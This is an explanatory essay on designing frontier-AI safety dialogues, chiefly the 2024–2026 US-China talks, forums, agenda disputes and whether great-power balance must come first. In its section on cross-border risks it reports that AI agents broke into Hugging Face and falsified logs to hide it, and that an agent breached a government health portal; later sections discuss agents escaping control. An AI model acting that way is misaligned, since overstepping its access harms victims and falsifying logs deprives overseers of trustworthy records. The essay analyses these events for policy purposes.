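# Designing multilateral dialogues on frontier AI safety, and whether they need a balance among the great powers

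## What these dialogues are and which exist in December 2026

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a frontier model from 2023 is ordinary in 2026. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these models. Since late 2023, governments have met about the dangers of frontier AI in several forums, the smallest with two members and the largest open to every member state of the United Nations. A multilateral dialogue on frontier AI safety is a set of recurring talks in which three or more governments exchange views on those dangers or prepare commitments about them. Whoever designs one must decide its purpose, who attends, how it runs and what members can check about one another. People also disagree about timing, and some hold that such talks cannot be credible until the great powers are in balance, a word with at least four meanings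 in this debate.

### Why the risks cross borders

A government can regulate the AI companies on its own soil, but that does little to protect its citizens from models that foreign companies build. Those models can cause harm most directly over the internet. An AI agent, a model that carries out a task by taking a series of actions on a computer, can try to reach any machine that is online. During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 agents running on models from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Governments want an incident channel, an agreed line for warning each other of serious AI incidents, for cases like this, where the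 developer and the victim are in different countries.

Models can also cross borders. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, it cannot take them back. Anyone in any country with enough hardware can then use them to run the model, and can train its safeguards away. Companies can also rent hardware across borders, which lets them use powerful chips that their own country does not have.

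Competition also spreads risk, but less visibly. A government that makes its companies test for longer before a release delays only them, and it may fear that a rival will use the time to catch up. According to VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US National Security Council official, said that the United States has an advantage, but China is close enough to believe it can close the gap, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

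### Dialogues, negotiations and treaties

In a dialogue, governments tell one another how they see a problem and what they are doing about it. They don't have to concede anything or agree on a text. In a negotiation, they bargain over the wording of commitments, and each side gives something up to get something else. A negotiation can produce a treaty, which is a written agreement that binds states under international law, usually after each has ratified it at home. A political commitment, which falls between talk and a treaty, is a promise that governments publish but could break without breaking the law. Nearly everything that governments have agreed on frontier AI is a political commitment. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a treaty, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it excludes national defence.

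One meeting can include both negotiation and dialogue. In September 2026, American and Chinese officials negotiated over tariffs and exchanged views on AI in the same round of consultations. The AI part was mostly a dialogue, although it led to a promise to set up an incident channel, and the two sides will still have to negotiate what counts as an incident.

Diplomats also sort talks by who takes part. In track 1, officials speak for their governments. In track 2, private experts such as scientists, retired officials and people from companies meet without serving officials. Because they cannot commit a state to anything, they can try out ideas that a serving official could not voice. Track 1.5 mixes officials and private experts, and the officials often attend in a personal capacity. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a track 2 dialogue on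 AI and national security since 2019. It began more than four years before the official dialogue between the two countries.

A minilateral forum includes only the few states needed for a given aim, so the right membership depends on the aim. In mid-November 2026 the United States and nine other countries reportedly signed a declaration on AI. Those ten may have been enough if the aim was to align the policies of like-minded governments, but China's absence was a serious gap if the aim was to reduce the danger from frontier models wherever companies build them. Jiemian's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理，不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026) reports that Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, was asked about the declaration on 16 November. She said that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not draw ideological lines in the field or form closed and exclusive circles.

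Her objection concerns one of two kinds of credibility. Members of a forum may believe one another's commitments, or outsiders may accept the forum as legitimate, and it can easily have one kind without the other. If the United States and China warned each other reliably of accidents for several years, each would have reason to believe the other's next promise, yet Brazil or Kenya might still ask who authorised them to settle the matter. Hardly anyone disputes a UN meeting's right to exist, but a general statement by 193 governments gives a defence ministry little reason to trust its rival.

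### The forums

Five forums matter most for frontier AI at the end of 2026. Britain started a series of AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and other governments have hosted the later ones. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, formed a network in November 2024 and renamed it a year later, dropping the word "safety". China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai, in July 2025, and the UN General Assembly created its Global Dialogue on AI Governance the following month. The US-China dialogue, in its present form, is the newest of the five.

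| Forum | Members | Mandate | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit series (Bletchley Park 2023, Seoul 2024, Paris 2025, New Delhi 2026) | Governments that the host invites; 28 countries and the EU signed the first declaration | Frontier AI safety at first, later also AI's uses and economic effects | Non-binding declarations; voluntary safety commitments by companies |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN member states | Discussion of AI governance outside the military field | Summaries by the co-chairs; a separate panel of 40 scientists supplies evidence |
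| International network of AI safety institutes | Ten founders: nine countries, among them the US, the UK and Japan, and the EU | Shared methods for testing advanced models | Joint testing exercises and technical guidance |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (Chinese proposal) | Open to states that wish to join | Cooperation on AI development and governance, with stress on developing countries | The proposal of July 2025, published with a Chinese action plan on AI governance |
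| US-China dialogue | The United States and China | Risks and benefits of AI | One session in September 2026; an agreement to create an incident channel |

None of the five can bind its members. They differ considerably in coverage, the share of the world's frontier AI development or computing power that falls under their members' jurisdiction. China did not help found the network of institutes, so the network covers only one of the two leading countries. Both countries signed the Bletchley Park declaration and have seats at the UN, but the United States does not favour the UN route. In September 2025 a White House official told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. China, meanwhile, formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 (Asia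 Times, 2026), though a partnership with China does not make a country a member of the proposed organisation.

### The US-China talks up to the Beijing summit

Strictly, a multilateral dialogue needs at least three governments. But most frontier AI development takes place under American or Chinese jurisdiction, and a multilateral forum can do little about frontier models that those two governments refuse to discuss.

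Official talks on AI between the United States and China go back to 15 November 2023, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI systems. The first session took six months to arrange and was held in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The United States sent technical experts and officials from the National Security Council and the State Department to discuss how AI systems fail. China sent diplomats, led by the head of the foreign ministry's department for North America, and they wanted the United States to lift its export controls on advanced chips. Neither delegation included the people the other needed to meet.

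The two governments published separate accounts of the Geneva talks and no joint text. The White House called the discussion candid and constructive and said the American side had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said its delegation had objected to American restrictions on China's AI sector and had backed the UN as the main channel for governing the technology. The two governments cooperated more at the UN in New York that year, each supporting the other's General Assembly resolution on AI. The Assembly adopted the American resolution, on safe AI, in March 2024 and the Chinese one, on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, in July.

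The only substantive commitment of the period came on 16 November 2024 in Lima, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment does not mention early warning, targeting or conventional arms, and neither government offered the other a way to check it. Both governments included the sentence in their published accounts of the meeting, so neither can deny having agreed to it. A later understanding on military AI has not met even this low standard.

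The talks stopped after Geneva. Donald Trump took office in January 2025, tariffs came to dominate the relationship, and he and Xi met in South Korea that October without reviving the AI sessions. The leaders next discussed AI at a summit two years after Geneva, and officials held their next session about 28 months after it.

Trump paid a state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the two presidents wanted "a constructive relationship of strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". China also used the phrase "strategic stability", but Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and found that the two sides meant different things by it. In her reading, Washington presented a package of deals, while Beijing presented a doctrine about how great powers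 should treat each other.

The summit mattered for AI as an opening for further talks. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) wrote ten days later that it had helped move AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue between the two countries. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists consulted by Stanford's DigiChina project were more guarded. They were unsure how much the newly announced channels for consultation in science and technology would achieve, and they discussed crucial issues that the leaders had left for their next meeting. Their caution seems right, because the Geneva session also followed an agreement between leaders to talk, and it led to no second session.

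### From the September agreement to the eve of the G20

Reuters reported on 21 July 2026 that the US and Chinese governments were planning an official AI dialogue. By September, according to Asia Times, the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property were due to top the agenda of Xi's return visit to Washington. Chinese state media and commentators claimed that the Trump administration had asked for the talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. American officials cited the danger of accidents and misuse. Both explanations could be true, and only the people who made the decision could say how much each reason mattered.

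The session took place on the weekend before the summit, during the two countries' trade consultations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led for the United States and Vice Premier He Lifeng for China. Bessent then told CNBC that the two countries had agreed on a formal AI dialogue with an emergency line for AI safety incidents, as reported in Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. He wanted the two sides to reach a common understanding of the main risks, among which he named agents that escape control and non-state actors, particularly in cyberspace. He also blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face attack and expected senior officials to meet again in Shenzhen about two months later. All of this is Bessent's account, and the Chinese side at first confirmed much less. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report from the state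 news agency Xinhua, described the exchanges during the consultations as "candid, in-depth and constructive".

On 24 September a spokesman for China's commerce ministry called the session the first dialogue on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Officials of the two countries had already held an AI dialogue in Geneva in 2024, under different leaders and through the foreign-policy side of both governments. The trade channel was new in September 2026, as was having a finance minister and a vice premier in charge.

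On Friday 25 September, the White House published a fact sheet on the results of the three-day leaders' summit (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The United States and China would create a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a communication channel for SI incidents. The White House also claimed that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

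Beijing published the same substance under a different name. The Chinese magazine Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) describes the agreement as covering a channel for AI-related incidents and a "China-US AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next session due in November. On 28 September the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun still used the term artificial intelligence. According to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), he said China was ready to continue the intergovernmental dialogue with the United States and insisted on the UN's central role in governing AI. Both governments have therefore reported the dialogue, the planned channel and the November date, but only Washington has reported an agreement about terminology.

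CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts valued the working groups set up there as a way to keep disputes from escalating. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what one side would tell the other. According to VOA, McGuire thought even these limited results might be close to the most that the relationship could bear. That judgement is hard to test from outside, but it fits with Trump's remarks at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

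Those remarks come from a speech that Bessent gave in New York on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The speech is the fullest public description of the dialogue by an American official. Bessent wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. Exchanging testing practices would go further than what the governments had published in September, but so far it is only an expectation.

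Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. It was their third meeting of the year. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described the mood as warm, but export controls were a source of tension. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese entities can rent in data centres abroad. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that farm trade was more straightforward than AI or semiconductors, and that both sides might prefer to start with something easy and build trust from there.

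Xi called for coordination in general terms, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). He said that the two governments should act on what the presidents had agreed, that communication between their teams should keep pace, and that they should manage the differences they could not yet resolve. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". These remarks concern the relationship as a whole and should not be read as a proposal on frontier AI. The article also mentions talks on crisis communication between the two defence ministries in Washington on 2 and 3 November, but these belong to a separate military mechanism and are no substitute for the AI incident channel.

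At the APEC summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He called the technology almost completely good, with some bad elements that people had to watch. But he also said that he and Xi had agreed that AI guardrails were good, The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports. These statements are compatible if he meant guardrails that each country sets for itself or that two countries arrange between them. On that reading, he could accept a bilateral channel but would probably not accept a global regulator. The administration has not published a text that would settle which guardrails he meant.

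On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration, the closest thing to a great-power forum that week. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, summarizes their agreement in four points, none of them about AI: reform of the UN, more refined fuel, limits on international courts, and the old statement that nobody should fight a nuclear war. The three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, and Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply.

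The most quoted result on AI from Shenzhen came from Bessent alone, who told CNBC a day later, on 20 November, after returning to Washington, that the two presidents had agreed on keeping humans in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports two versions of what he said. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. He then said that no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved. The second version would allow a general to order an attack in which a swarm of drones then picks its own targets, but the words about "any military decisions" would not. Involvement is also weaker than the control that Biden and Xi had affirmed in Lima for nuclear weapons, since a person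 who approves a machine's recommendation in a few seconds is involved.

VOA pointed out that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had yet explained how it would work. Until Beijing confirms it or Washington publishes a text, it rests on Bessent's account of a conversation. That account may still be true, and he had reason to be careful about what he attributed to Xi in public, but nobody can hold either government to any particular wording.

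The governments had also promised a further session of the dialogue by November, but they have not visibly confirmed that they held it. The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen does not count as that session. Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue, and on 24 November, five days after it, Caixin still described the next round as due that month. The Taiwanese newspaper group UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed the date as 27 November and that their teams had been working through the agenda, participants and topics, partly online. A single outlet's report is weak evidence even that a session was planned for that day.

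The G20 summit in Miami had not yet taken place in early December and is scheduled for 14 and 15 December, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reported on 5 December that Trump had said Xi would attend. Putin is sending a senior official in his place. The main themes are deregulation, energy security and new technologies, according to Mediafax's *Putin l-a refuzat pe Trump* (2026), so AI could come up in the plenary as well as between Trump and Xi. A meeting between the two in Miami would be their fourth in 2026 and would come less than four weeks before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

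## Choosing the aim and the agenda

### Five aims, from talk to limits

A forum's aim determines what its members must tell one another and whom they must send. The five aims below are ordered from least to most demanding.

| Aim | What members disclose | Which officials must attend | Success after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of views | The risks each government worries about, and the rules and tests it already has | Diplomats and policy officials, with a few people who understand the models | Each delegation can describe the other's safeguards accurately |
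| Warning of incidents | That something serious has happened, which systems it may reach and how to contain it | Duty officers with authority to contact a foreign government at once; cyber-defence staff | Each side has named an office, and both have answered every message in a drill |
| Shared testing methods | How each side looks for dangerous abilities in a model | Staff of government testing bodies, advised by companies | Two teams test the same public model and can explain any difference in their results |
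| Common standards | Draft rules, and the test results that companies must report | Regulators who can change the rules at home | Members agree on one definition, and at least two of them write it into domestic rules |
| Verified limits on development | The location and use of large computing clusters | Ministers, security services, lawyers and inspectors | Members agree on what they would count and try it out at one site |

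An exchange of views can be useful even between rivals who don't trust each other. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls his version "AI safety in parallel". Each country makes its own models safer for its own reasons, and the dialogue lets each see what the other is doing. Without that, he argues, leaders will assume that the other side has dropped all caution to win. An official who claims to take a risk seriously may be bluffing, but a long technical discussion usually reveals whether his government has thought about it. There is plenty to ask about. In *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (The Korea Times), Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke cites a count by the research group Concordia AI, which found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year.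 The exchange would have achieved something if American officials could say a year from now what the other five do.

Sharing test methods is riskier, because a test of whether a model can design a pathogen is partly a guide to building a model that can. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, would let the two sides discuss how to organise red teams, the groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave, but not share the prompts they use to extract sensitive data or the specialist biological knowledge that developers feed into models. Sheehan suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable is worth giving even to an adversary. Nobody can measure safety or capability that precisely, so the experts would have to judge case by case.

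National rules already contain some material for common standards. According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a South Korean decree, a Chinese technical framework and an American draft bill all single out models trained with roughly 10²⁶ computing operations or more. But the governments chose these similar thresholds separately, not by agreement, and Trump opposes any "globalist" regulation. Limits on development are harder still to agree on. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* argues for talking but signing nothing, because a research programme that obeys a treaty looks the same as one that breaks it, so the side that complies falls behind.

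The American and Chinese governments have so far committed only to exchanging views and warning of incidents. They have published no commitment to a common standard or a limit.

### The dispute over the next phase

American specialists disagreed during 2026 about how much the talks should attempt. In a July Brookings article, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) criticised two positions as too ambitious. They said Chris McGuire wanted agreements that would constrain AI development in both countries, and Paul Triolo, an industry analyst at the consultancy DGA Group, wanted a "crisis management mechanism" with agreed red lines.

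In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire is more patient than their summary suggests. He wants constraints eventually but thinks no effective agreement is possible yet. He estimated that China was about eight months behind the United States and thought its leaders believed they could catch up. As long as they believe this, he argues, they will refuse any limit that would keep them in second place, and nobody could verify their compliance if they accepted one. He would therefore hold narrow safety talks now while tightening export controls to extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. Chinese leaders, he expects, would then fear American models enough to want limits on them, and would comply with a deal themselves for fear of being caught. He dreads the alternative of waiting for a disaster, and points out that Washington and Moscow got no results from nuclear talks until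 the Cuban Missile Crisis, then signed two agreements within nine months of it.

Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* quotes Triolo's response to a similar argument by the AI company Anthropic. He wrote that a strategy which publicly treats Chinese progress as illicit would make technical safety talks harder. Kimmel, a former US diplomat and a fellow at the research group GovAI, observes in ChinaTalk that China seems to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating from behind. McGuire cites China's refusal of arms control as a sign of bad faith, but China refused while its arsenal was much smaller than America's, which is some evidence against his prediction that China would negotiate if it were further behind in AI.

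Triolo does not expect arms control. His red lines would cover AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, the theft of models and their use by third parties. Red lines are attractive because a crisis leaves little time to find out what the other side considers intolerable. Some Chinese experts have similar views, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Her colleague Sun Chenghao considers agreed red lines essential in nuclear command because he thinks a total ban on AI there is unrealistic.

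MacCarthy and Schonander answer that red lines need a minimum of trust, which the two governments must first rebuild. Until then, they want specialists from both governments to meet regularly and share what they know about testing and reducing risks, without either side making its conduct depend on the other's. Their model is the 2024 statement on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. They argue that each government already had its own reasons to do this, and that the two negotiated only when and where to say so.

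That precedent also shows how limited their method is. It works when a safeguard doesn't require a government to give up anything it wants to keep, and McGuire thinks nuclear launch may be the only military use of AI where that is true. An exchange of practices can help if governments neglect a danger because they don't understand it or because they misjudge their rival. But governments that understand the danger and fear losing the race will hold back only if the other side does, so they have to bargain. Sheehan, who also favours the modest approach, concedes that it may not be enough.

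These writers differ little, though, about the next meeting. McGuire, MacCarthy and Schonander all want a narrow agenda that leaves out export controls. McGuire disagrees with the other two about what Washington should do outside the talks. Events have also moved the dialogue towards Triolo's position. The two governments agreed in September to set up an incident channel, which will be of little use until both sides have some shared idea of which incidents are serious. MacCarthy and Schonander are probably right that agreed red lines should come later, but a short list of events that warrant using the channel cannot wait as long.

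### Getting items on and off the agenda

Godek and Elmgren write in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that official dialogues between Washington and Beijing last when the meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see some value in them. A workable test for putting a danger on the first agenda is that it would harm both countries, whoever caused it, and that neither is already using it against the other.

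Biological misuse passes the test easily, since neither government wants a terrorist to have a new pathogen. Cyberattack passes only if the item is confined to non-state actors. Both governments want to stop criminals from using AI to break into banks, but Washington also accuses Beijing of operations against American infrastructure. Loss of human control seemed unlikely to pass in the middle of the year. By November, however, Bessent had named runaway agents as a main risk, and Xi had called for coordination to keep AI "always under human control", as Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports, citing Xinhua. Mass persuasion fails, although GCSP lists it as another danger on which governments converge. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that the American complaints about misuse at Geneva in 2024 probably included disinformation,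 and the two governments will not agree about censorship.

A Chinese proposal would produce much the same list. Tsinghua University's centre for international security (CISS) suggests sorting risks into misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and systemic risks. The last group is better left for later, because it could include almost any effect of AI on society.

Participants will raise grievances whatever the agenda says, so each grievance needs another forum. Kimmel would leave export controls to the economic channels that already handle them. MacCarthy and Schonander would also exclude Chinese access to American models and any pressure on China to give up open models, whose weights developers publish. They would still welcome work on making open models safer. The exclusions have to bind both sides. Thorbecke notes that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated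 with China's state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another means of containment. Chinese officials would have reason to believe this if they were told not to raise chips and were then pressed to give up open models.

Vague wording can also bring a grievance back into the talks. In 2015 the United States and China promised not to support cyber theft "with the intent" of helping their companies, and Kimmel considers the promise unenforceable because neither government trusted the other to judge intent. When Xi calls for "secure and controllable" AI, he may mean protecting users or protecting Chinese technology from foreigners. The delegations should find out which he means before putting the phrase in a joint text.

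Issue linkage, which makes progress on one subject depend on concessions on another, is harder to keep out because leaders can impose it from above, sometimes as a punishment. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate change. A milder case came in November 2026, when the US tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The Chinese account of the meeting still promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. But a promise is easy to make, and the November session is still unconfirmed.

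### "Chips for safety"

The boldest linkage proposed is a trade of "chips for safety", in which the United States would ease its export controls on advanced AI chips and China would commit to stronger safety measures. Singer, Sheehan and the Brookings writers reject any such deal, but Sebastian Mallaby, McGuire's colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks one is worth considering.

In an interview with The Wire China, Mallaby argues that the United States should loosen the controls, but only if both it and China agree to review models before release, much as regulators review medicines, and to stop the publication of weights. Anthropic announced in April that its model Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software, and it withheld the model from the public. If a Chinese company published the weights of a similar model, criminals and terrorists would have it too, and the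 American lead would protect nobody. He thinks the controls have left China only about six months behind, so the United States would give up little by loosening them. Other countries would have to follow the agreement, because none of them has its own supply of the technology. He acknowledges that his evidence is about thirty conversations during eight days in China, and his own Chinese translator told him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything but accelerating.

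McGuire disputed this estimate when the two men debated it on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*. He said that each generation of frontier models needs more chips, so the controls hurt more every year, and the United States would lose far more than six months by giving them up. He admitted that the controls had gaps, since Chinese companies could at that time legally train models on American cloud services. The November rules were meant to curtail such remote access. The chips that Washington already lets China buy may also have little value as an offer, and a serious one would probably have to include something better. Reuters reported that Bessent said on 20 November that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can buy under licence.

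Under this trade, China could also drop most of its safety commitments later without anyone outside noticing, while the United States could not take back chips it had delivered. McGuire pointed out in the podcast that rented computing would be easier to withdraw, because an American cloud company can cut off a customer. Mallaby doubted that the companies would know which customers were Chinese.

Sheehan objects on different grounds, arguing that safety work takes sustained effort and that a government will do it badly if it does it only as a concession. This is convincing for research and testing, but less so for a ban on publishing weights. A government can enforce such a ban for entirely cynical reasons, and the world would notice if a company broke it. The ban is therefore the easiest commitment to verify among those Washington could bargain for. But Washington might make concessions to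 get something China will do anyway. Mallaby himself expects Beijing to restrict Mythos-class models at home to protect its own networks, though he fears it might still let companies publish them abroad. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see pressure on its open models as an attack on its competitiveness.

Trading chips for safety is therefore a poor item for a first agenda. It would put the two countries' most bitter dispute at the centre of the talks before either side could check what it was getting. The idea may return if governments ever negotiate verified limits, because each side will then have to give up something valuable, and Chinese companies say they lack chips most of all.

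### The staffing problem

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, where the people who know how to test frontier models are not the people who can commit the state. Neither country has one body that combines testing, security authority and diplomacy.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, has the deepest testing expertise in Washington. It tests companies' models by voluntary agreement and cannot stop a release. Its political standing is also weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head after four days. The National Security Agency has far more influence, but an intelligence agency is an awkward choice for a first meeting with China. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since 2024.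 Diplomacy is the State Department's job, but Treasury Secretary Bessent leads the talks with a small staff.

China divides responsibility for AI among several bodies. The Cyberspace Administration clears AI services for release, and the security ministries handle cyber threats. The foreign ministry speaks for China abroad but cannot direct these agencies. The nearest Chinese counterpart to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutes that does not test models itself, though some of its members do.

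Asia Society argues that when leaders endorse talks without building the offices to carry them out, they get "a channel, not a process", though it does not claim that the lack of offices matters more than mistrust. How much it matters depends on the aim of the talks. Governments can exchange views with the staff they have. An incident channel needs someone on duty with permission to speak, and public statements still did not name an office for this in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Common standards need a regulator on each side, and the United States has none for frontier models.

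McGuire and the Brookings writers describe the Geneva session of 2024 as American experts facing Chinese diplomats, but Asia Society blames generalists on both sides. McGuire served in the administration that sent the American team, so he is well informed but not neutral. The American team's leaders held technology posts at the White House and the State Department, so they specialized in policy rather than in testing models. If Asia Society is right, Washington as well as Beijing has to change whom it sends. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that each delegation pair senior officials with technical experts from the agencies, and Singer would have AI companies advise the American side on what it can safely reveal.

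### Planning a first meeting

Kimmel wrote his advice before the September summit, but most of it still applies. He would start with one or two working groups on the most tractable subjects, have them share information they lose little by sharing, and ask more of them as they gain experience. To find those subjects, he asked 13 people to rate 12 topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility and for value. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six came from track 2 dialogues and AI safety work. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable. The former officials gave only two topics better than even odds of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other six people were more hopeful about nearly every topic. The topics with the highest combined scores were chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and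 explosive threats; biosecurity controls on models; non-state actors; and nuclear risk.

The thirteen people came from one man's professional circle and included no Chinese officials, so their views cannot settle what Beijing would accept. The gap between the groups is still worth noticing, because those who had negotiated with China expected less than the others did.

Kimmel also wants Washington to invite public comments on the agenda, as it did for the US-China Board of Trade, a body for negotiating tariff cuts. Much of the expertise is in companies and universities, so officials could ask them which safety efforts would fail unless both countries took part. He wants the governments to talk directly about incidents they have already seen and what they learned.

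The China analyst Bill Bishop proposed a format for such a meeting in his newsletter, Sinocism, drafting it with an AI model. He suggests two-day meetings every quarter at three levels: principals, senior officials and technical experts. His opening agenda also includes financial stability and employment, which is too much for a first meeting. The agenda below keeps his three levels but covers fewer subjects. It is illustrative, and no government has adopted it.

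| Session | Subject | Who leads | Result to aim for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, early morning | Scope: what the meeting covers, and where chip controls and other grievances go instead | Principals | A one-page list of subjects and exclusions |
| Day 1, late morning | Biological and chemical misuse by non-state actors | Health, security and testing staff | Each side's account of the threat and its safeguards |
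| Day 1, afternoon | How each country organises tests before release, without prompts or biological data | Testing staff, with company advisers on call | One public model that both will test |
| Day 1, late afternoon | Key terms in English and Chinese, such as "incident" and "controllable" | Diplomats and technical staff | A short glossary that records disagreements |
| Day 2, early morning | AI agents that escape control: one past case from each side | Cyber-defence and testing staff | Lessons that both sides can pass to their companies |
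| Day 2, late morning | The incident channel | Senior officials | A named office on each side and a date for a drill |
| Day 2, afternoon | Working groups and the next meeting | Principals | One or two groups with written tasks; a fixed date |

Nuclear command is missing from the agenda, although Bishop would give it top priority among security issues and Kimmel's former officials thought it feasible. Military officers need to take part in talks on it, and neither Bessent nor He Lifeng commands any.

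## Must balance come first? The argument and the historical record

Drafting an agenda for a first meeting is worthwhile only if the two governments can gain something by meeting now. Some writers doubt that they can, at least on control of the technology, because they think rivals bargain seriously only once they are in balance. How plausible this is depends on what balance means.

### Four meanings of balance

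The most common meaning of balance is capability parity, in which rival powers have roughly equal AI capability. Rivals with equal capability can still be unequal in other ways. In 1922 Britain and the United States agreed to keep battle fleets of the same size, but Britain owed the United States large war debts and could hardly have afforded a long shipbuilding race against it.

Two powers are mutually vulnerable when an AI failure or misuse could seriously harm each of them and neither could prevent it alone. They need not be equally strong. In the nuclear cases below, the harm is a deliberate attack. The political scientist James Fearon, in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, expects nuclear rivals to remain vulnerable to each other even if one gains a huge lead in AI. The leader could never test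 a disarming strike under real conditions, and the other side could respond with decoys, disconnected systems or other ways of delivering its weapons. Fearon worries more that advanced AI would put weapons of mass destruction within reach of individuals and small groups, a danger that a lead in AI would not remove.

A balance of leverage exists when each power can withhold something the other needs. China has leverage over the United States without matching the United States in chips. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, recalls that in autumn 2025 China issued severe export controls on rare earths, which chipmakers need (Sullivan, 2026, *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*). Iran is an extreme example. The Hoover Institution historian Niall Ferguson points out that it closed the Strait of Hormuz with threats and a few drone attacks after the United States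 had wrecked most of its armed forces (Ferguson, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*).

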